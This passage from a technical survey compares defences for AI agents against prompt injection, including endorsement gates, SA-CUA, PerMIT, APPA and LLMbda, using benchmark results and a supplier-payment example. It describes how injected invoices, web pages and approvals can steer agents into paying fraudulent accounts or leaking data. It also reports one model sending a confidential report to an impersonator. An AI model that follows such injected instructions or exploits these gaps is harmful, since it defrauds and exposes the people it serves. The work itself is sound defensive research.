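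LLMbda's theorems treat tools and data sources as part of the program, which was true of the simulated bank in the benchmark but wouldn't be true of the firm's real bank and mail server. The proof about the interpreter also assumes that a model's reply depends only on the conversation it receives. A provider whose model carried information from one customer conversation into another would break that assumption, and LLMbda has no check that would detect this.

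### Sandboxes and other limits on damage

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, whatever the agent has read. Willison recommends similar limits on links and images, because displaying an image from an attacker's website can send private data there. These limits are simpler than labels, but they can't distinguish good and bad uses of a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, an injection can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. The supplier agent needs access to both email and the bank, so a sandbox could stop it from uploading records to an unknown website but not from paying the wrong account.

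*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language to set finer limits on what an agent can do. The agent submits code, and the compiler rejects it if it uses a permission the agent doesn't hold. Code that handles classified data may calculate with it but may not write files or use the network. Untrusted text can still influence the agent to misuse any permission it does hold. A firm using this method also has to trust the compiler, the library of permitted operations and the software that runs the code.

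Researchers have rarely tested such designs with adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested one on Progent, which uses fixed rules to check each tool call but lets a language model write and update them. With a small agent model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, written to make the rule-writing model permit the attacker's action, succeeded 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one handwritten attack, and disguising the request may have made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

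Gates and separation differ in what they promise, and also in what a developer can do after they fail:

| | Gate | Architectural separation |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Nothing about new attacks; tests give an error rate for the attacks tried | No untrusted text can change the protected outcomes, if the assumptions hold |
| What the firm must trust | A model's judgement of texts that nobody has tested | The labels, the tracking, the enforcing code and the trusted sources |
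| How failure appears | Some attacks get through, and a persistent attacker finds more | A missing label or untracked route works for an attacker every time, or an attack uses something the rules leave open, such as the amount of a bill |
| How developers repair it | They retrain the model or move the threshold, and other texts may still get through | They correct the label, rule or code, which closes that route to every text |
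| What it costs in usefulness | False alarms: in AgentDojo, Prompt Guard cost almost nothing, while PIGuard stopped nearly half of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete | Refusals of tasks that depend on untrusted data: CaMeL's checks nearly halved the banking tasks completed, and adopting CaMeL means rewriting the agent |

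## Controlled ways for untrusted values to cross the boundary

A firm that never lets untrusted data affect a payment can't pay its suppliers, because the amounts it owes are in their invoices. Many designs for architectural separation therefore allow some untrusted values to be endorsed, or relabelled as trusted. Whatever decides which values to endorse is a promotion gate. Its decision is easier than judging whether a whole email is safe, because it considers one value whose purpose the developer knows. But later checks treat an endorsed value as trusted, so they won't catch a mistaken endorsement.

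Endorsement, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted, doesn't have to weaken every protection. Garby and colleagues proved that in LLMbda it can't make a secret public, whatever an attacker writes. It does remove the guarantee that untrusted content can't influence trusted actions, so the system's safety depends on how it chooses which values to endorse.

### Keeping the value out of its own test

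*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* takes the principle of robust endorsement from work that Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers published in 2001 and extended with Andrei Sabelfeld in 2006. Under this principle, the value being tested may not influence the expectation that the system compares it with, or the procedure that makes the comparison. It may influence only whether the two match. If t is the trusted information and v is the untrusted value, then:

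- Expectation = E(t)
- The system accepts v only if v is in E(t)

A language model may work out E(t), the list of acceptable values, as long as it never sees the untrusted value v. Ordinary code then checks v against the list. An attacker who controls v can make the check fail but can't add anything to the list.

Asking a second model whether the value is right breaks the condition, because the model has to read v to answer. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A package name can contain several words, so an attacker could choose a name that includes a claim that it is correct, and the second model might accept the claim. An account number can't contain such a claim, but a model can't judge the number without access to the right one.

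A test that the untrusted value cannot influence must also be narrow enough to exclude harmful values. If the test accepts any eight-digit number, for example, every fraudulent account number of that length will pass.

### A short list of permitted answers

A developer can limit an attacker by letting the quarantined model answer only from a list fixed in advance. If the list has n entries, each answer gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of control.

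Suppose the firm has eight registered suppliers. The quarantined model reads an invoice and names one of them, and code looks up that supplier's account number in the register. A hostile invoice then controls at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

Untrusted text in an invoice can change which of the eight suppliers gets paid, but it can't add a ninth. An eight-digit account number, by contrast, has 100 million possible values, or about 27 bits, so restricting the model to eight digits would not keep out a fraudster's account. The three-bit limit on choosing a supplier applies to each answer separately, so ten invoices could carry up to 30 bits, enough to choose among about a billion combinations of payees.

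Garby and colleagues show how to enforce such a list in LLMbda. The program endorses a copy of the untrusted value, then releases the copy only if it is on the list. Otherwise, the program continues with the original value, which is still untrusted. The endorsement has to come before the check because LLMbda treats anything that depends on a check on an untrusted value as untrusted. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved the log₂ n limit for this construction.

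*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* objects that even one bit can steer an agent into a harmful action. If the agent uses the quarantined model to check whether an invoice is marked as already approved by the firm, a false "yes" could lead to a payment. Three bits that only sort emails into harmless categories would do much less damage, so the developer needs to consider the worst entry on the list as well as the number of entries. Even with the eight suppliers, a dishonest one might redirect a competitor's payment to itself.

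In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in their design. Their agent can create a temporary branch of itself to read untrusted content and return a form with fixed fields, such as a support ticket's number, severity and component. The form rules out free text, but a hijacked branch can still enter a false severity. The system therefore treats the answers as untrusted unless its operator has explicitly decided to trust them.

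### An expectation formed without the value

SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its privileged model sees each screenshot with the untrusted parts blacked out. A quarantined model sees the whole screen and can return values of fixed types, such as a date or a package name. The privileged model receives only a variable name for each value until the value passes a check. SA-CUA does not accept yes-or-no answers from the quarantined model, because there is rarely anything to check them against.

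In the Python example, the privileged model can list five packages that would do the job without seeing the forum thread. Code then checks whether the name from the forum is on that list. "Termcolor" passes, and a package that isn't listed fails however many people in the thread recommend it. Checking only that the package exists on PyPI, Python's public package index, would not be enough, because anyone can add a package there. Only trusted maintainers can add programs to the Ubuntu archive, so SA-CUA accepts a name that it finds there.

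SA-CUA takes people's addresses from a contact book that the user maintains. When a command comes from a web page, SA-CUA splits it into parts, checks each part, and runs a version it has rebuilt. In one test, the injected text claimed that the agent had to stop the computer's printing service before downloading a project. SA-CUA could endorse the download but not the command to stop the printing service, because the privileged model had not declared that it needed to control such services.

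The method depends on finding a source that the attacker doesn't control. SA-CUA sometimes confirms the name of a software project by searching GitHub, where anyone can publish. The researchers accept this risk because some names can't be checked anywhere else.

The firm could use the same method to limit the amount it pays, which a rule about account numbers does not restrict. If it ordered goods for £1,200 and allows 2% for extra charges, its software could reject any invoice above £1,224. A hostile invoice could then overcharge it by at most £24. Without a purchase order or an agreed price, the firm would have nothing to compare the amount with.

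### Tests of SA-CUA

The evaluation compared SA-CUA with an ordinary agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use. It used three sets of attacks. In the first, the agent could finish its task without reading the injection. In the second, the injection posed as a necessary step. In the third, the injection replaced a value the task needed with a false one of the same type. The table gives results with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, as the privileged model. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

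| Tasks completed / attacks successful | Ordinary agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection separate from the task (42 tasks) | 81.7% / 4.8% | 61.1% / 0% | 88.9% / 0% |
| Injection posing as a necessary step (65) | 95.4% / 46.2% | 18.5% / 0% | 86.2% / 0% |
| Injection replacing a value (78) | 53.4% / 43.6% | 18.8% / 0% | 50.9% / 0% |
| Desktop tasks with no attack (36) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
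| Web tasks with no attack (99) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA's lead over CaMeL-CUA on the 65 tasks is slightly inflated. Before SA-CUA starts, a classifier rejects the user's request if it is too vague to check values against. In 14 of the tasks, the classifier rejected the request and SA-CUA received a clearer version, while the other agents worked from the vague one. On the other 51 tasks, SA-CUA completed about 91% and CaMeL-CUA about 23%, so the clearer wording explains little of the gap.

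To see how much the checks on values contributed, the researchers removed them, along with the limits on where the agent could click, and showed the privileged model the quarantined model's typed answers. Attacks then succeeded in only one of the 65 tasks and three of the 78, even though the 78 attacks were meant to exploit unchecked answers. Hiding the injected instructions evidently stopped most attacks, but the modified agent also failed nearly half of the 78 tasks for other reasons.

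SA-CUA did worst on email, the setting closest to the supplier mailbox. With Qwen, it completed 8% of the email tasks in the third set, compared with 83% of those on a copy of Reddit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 36% of the email tasks. Some of these tasks involved collecting invoices from several suppliers while an impostor sent a false one. SA-CUA never used the impostor's value, but it often ran out of steps or could not find what it needed on a mostly blacked-out screen.

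Other tasks are impossible under SA-CUA's rules. In one, the user asked to send $100 to a shop, using "the correct account number for the recipient". The number appeared only on an untrusted page, so SA-CUA could not endorse it. The ordinary agent made the payment. SA-CUA also can't buy a laptop that has to meet some condition if the seller's description is the only evidence that it does.

The attacks did not adapt to SA-CUA's checks, so the main reason to expect it to resist a persistent attacker is its design rather than these scores. The design doesn't protect secrets, so the agent could still put confidential information in a public post. SA-CUA's privileged model also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or the equivalent of 4.2 times as many after discounts for repeated text.

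A strong model may resist such attacks without these restrictions. On ten tasks that the researchers considered hard, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's standard safeguards completed every task and resisted every attack. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a confidential sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is secure, since seeing no successful attacks is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 26%.

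### Models that decide what is trusted

SA-CUA's guarantee also depends on blacking out the right parts of the screen. A web page mixes the site's own menus with comments from strangers, and a screenshot doesn't mark which is which. Deciding which parts the privileged model may see is therefore another gate.

An earlier method, untrusted content masking (UCM), shows everything except the regions that its rules identify as untrusted. SA-CUA hides everything except the regions that its rules identify as trusted. The researchers compared the two on 115 web pages whose elements they had labelled by hand, with a language model writing the rules for both methods:

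| Method and rule-writing model | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|
| UCM, Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| SA-CUA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| UCM, GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| SA-CUA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 56.3% |

SA-CUA exposed no untrusted free text, but it also hid most of the trusted content. Blacking out the whole screen would also score 0% in the first column. SA-CUA is near one extreme of the usual trade-off between false negatives and false positives, and UCM is near the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UCM, which works best when website owners supply the labels. The researchers also used a broader definition of untrusted content than UCM's developers did, which could make UCM's misses look more common.

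SA-CUA makes it hard for an attacker to influence the rules. The model that proposes them receives the page's structure, with each piece of text replaced by its length. A final audit reads the text, but the researchers consider it safe from manipulation because it can only remove rules that reveal something. However, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the rules exposed six pieces of untrusted free text before the audit and none after. A hostile page that led the auditor to keep a bad rule could therefore undo some of the audit's benefit.

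The rules also have to match the type of page. SA-CUA reuses them only on pages with the same site and address pattern, and this exposed no untrusted free text in tests. Using rules from a different type of page on the same site exposed 4.8% of the untrusted free text.

### Approval by the user

If no independent source can confirm a value, the system can ask the user. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for agents based on this idea. The memory trusts only what the user has typed and the exact values that someone has confirmed at a gate. The gate shows each value with its source and the user's original instruction. The agent receives a placeholder for anything else that comes from outside.

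The researchers proved two properties and checked the core of both proofs in Lean. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved for that tool. The second compares two runs that start in the same state, with the same user input and the same random choices. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, then the agent behaves the same way, however much the hidden untrusted content differs:

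same display and decisions ⇒ same behaviour

This is noninterference with an exception for what the gate displays. For any attack the design covers, the attacker can succeed only by getting a bad value approved.

The proofs assume that the approvals are right, but people who see many requests stop reading them. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* therefore avoids asking for confirmation during a task. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved the dangerous command they saw.

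PerMIT reduces the number of approval requests by storing each approval, which applies to one exact value and one tool. If someone approves an account number for the payment tool, the agent can use that number again next month without another request. But the approval isn't tied to the purpose or other details of the payment. If someone approves a fraudulent account number for a £50 bill, the agent could later send £5,000 to that account unless another check stops the payment.

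Users can also share approvals. Once enough people have approved an entry in the shared memory for the same tool, others can use it without confirming it. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each person an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. But a mistake can then affect people who never saw the request. If an entry needs N approvals, an attacker controls f of the accounts, and each honest reviewer independently catches a bad entry with probability q, then the chance that every honest reviewer misses it is

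(1 − q)^(N − f)

With ten approvals, three false accounts and reviewers who catch half of the bad entries, this is about 0.8%. If all the honest reviewers make the same mistakes, it is 50%. Jiang and colleagues also found in simulations that correlated errors raise the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from diverse models and users. (Their full bound adds the risk from a panel that settles disputes.)

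PerMIT can replace the person with a language model, which removes the fatigue but means the untrusted value can influence the model that checks it. On a benchmark of attacks planted in memory, none succeeded when a model ran the gate. However, only 0–10% succeeded when the gate approved everything, so the model had few attacks to stop. The model also rejected useful values. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent and a small Qwen model as the verifier, the main usefulness score fell from 90 to 50. Jiang and colleagues leave open how well such verifiers would resist attacks that adapt to them.

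### A classifier with a ceiling

In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues let a classifier assign labels but limit how much trust it can grant. Data from an unlabelled tool has an unknown trust level, and the agent can use it in intermediate steps. If a sensitive action requires a known level, the system runs a classifier that the operator has registered for such data, with a ceiling on the level it may assign. If no suitable classifier exists or the classifier fails, the system blocks the action.

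If L is the trust level already established for the agent's work, λ is the classifier's verdict and c is the ceiling, then

new level = min(L, λ), where λ ≤ c

The classifier therefore can't restore trust that the agent's work has already lost. Suppose the firm uses three levels: suspicious, plausible and trusted. It could cap the classifier for email attachments at "plausible", require "plausible" for adding a date to a calendar, and require "trusted" for choosing a payee. An attachment that fooled the classifier could then add a false date but not a false account number.

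The ceiling limits the damage from a wrong verdict, but it doesn't make wrong verdicts less common. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that the system never allows an action that complete and correct labels would have blocked, assuming the classifier never grants too much trust. If the firm set the ceiling at "trusted", security would again depend entirely on the classifier.

When a check blocks an action, APPA can refer it to an approver, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a language model. Each approval covers one exact call and doesn't relabel the data, so mistakenly approving a fraudulent payment wouldn't make the next one easier, whereas in PerMIT it could. However, the approver gets more requests as a result.

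In tests with three models, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA in place. Half of these runs used prompts that encouraged the agent to follow instructions in the content it read. With such prompts, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 40–69% of the time on one of the two benchmarks. But the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 1,320 different tasks would be.

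The controlled crossings account for much of APPA's usefulness. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an agent protected by APPA completed 88% of a set of business tasks. The completion rate fell to 56.5% when the researchers removed the temporary branches, and to 35% when they instead removed APPA's suggestions for resolving a block. No attack succeeded in either case. APPA also completed about twice as many of these tasks as two configurations of FIDES, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several restrictions that the tasks were designed to test.

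| Route | Can the value influence its own test? | What an attacker can still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of answers | No | Any entry on the list, including the most harmful |
| Independent expectation | No, if the attacker doesn't control the reference source | Any value that the expectation allows |
| Approval by a user or model | Yes | Any value that the approver accepts |
| Classifier with a ceiling | Yes | Any trust level up to the ceiling |

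### How one endorsement can lead to others

A mistaken endorsement can also let an attacker make more endorsements. This can happen in LLMbda because the system runs code that models write, and that code can contain endorsements.

As a partial safeguard, LLMbda doesn't let an endorsement make a value more trusted than the code that performs the endorsement. If the agent builds code from the text of a hostile attachment, that code is untrusted, and its endorsements have no effect. But if an earlier step endorsed the attachment's text by mistake, code built from that text counts as trusted, so it can endorse a false account number and then an inflated amount. Garby and colleagues call this a cascade.

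Their remedy is to mark every endorsed value. The mark spreads to anything the program derives from the value, and nothing removes it. A modified endorsement command rejects any value that already has the mark, and the system doesn't let models write code that uses the original command. In the example, the attachment's text gets the mark when the agent first endorses it. Everything the resulting code computes also has the mark, so the attempt to endorse the account number stops the run.

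Developers have to adjust the rest of the system to the marks. A payment tool that should accept endorsed values needs a rule that allows them. The firm could also keep a stricter rule for changes to its supplier register that blocks all endorsed values. The command has to stop the run instead of skipping a bad value, because LLMbda would treat the decision to skip it as untrusted and the endorsement would no longer work. An attacker might exploit these stops to interrupt legitimate tasks.

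Garby and colleagues also call their remedy "robust endorsement", but they mean that it prevents cascades, not that it stops a value from influencing its own test. They don't yet have a precise definition of the property it guarantees.

They expect the marks would not have blocked any of the endorsements in their banking agent, because none depended on an earlier one. The marks would also not have stopped the two successful attacks on the agent, because each needed only one endorsement of an altered payment file. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies trusting such a file, but the user can't have meant to authorise an attacker's changes to it. SA-CUA would probably have returned the request to the user before starting, because the payee and amount appeared only in the file.
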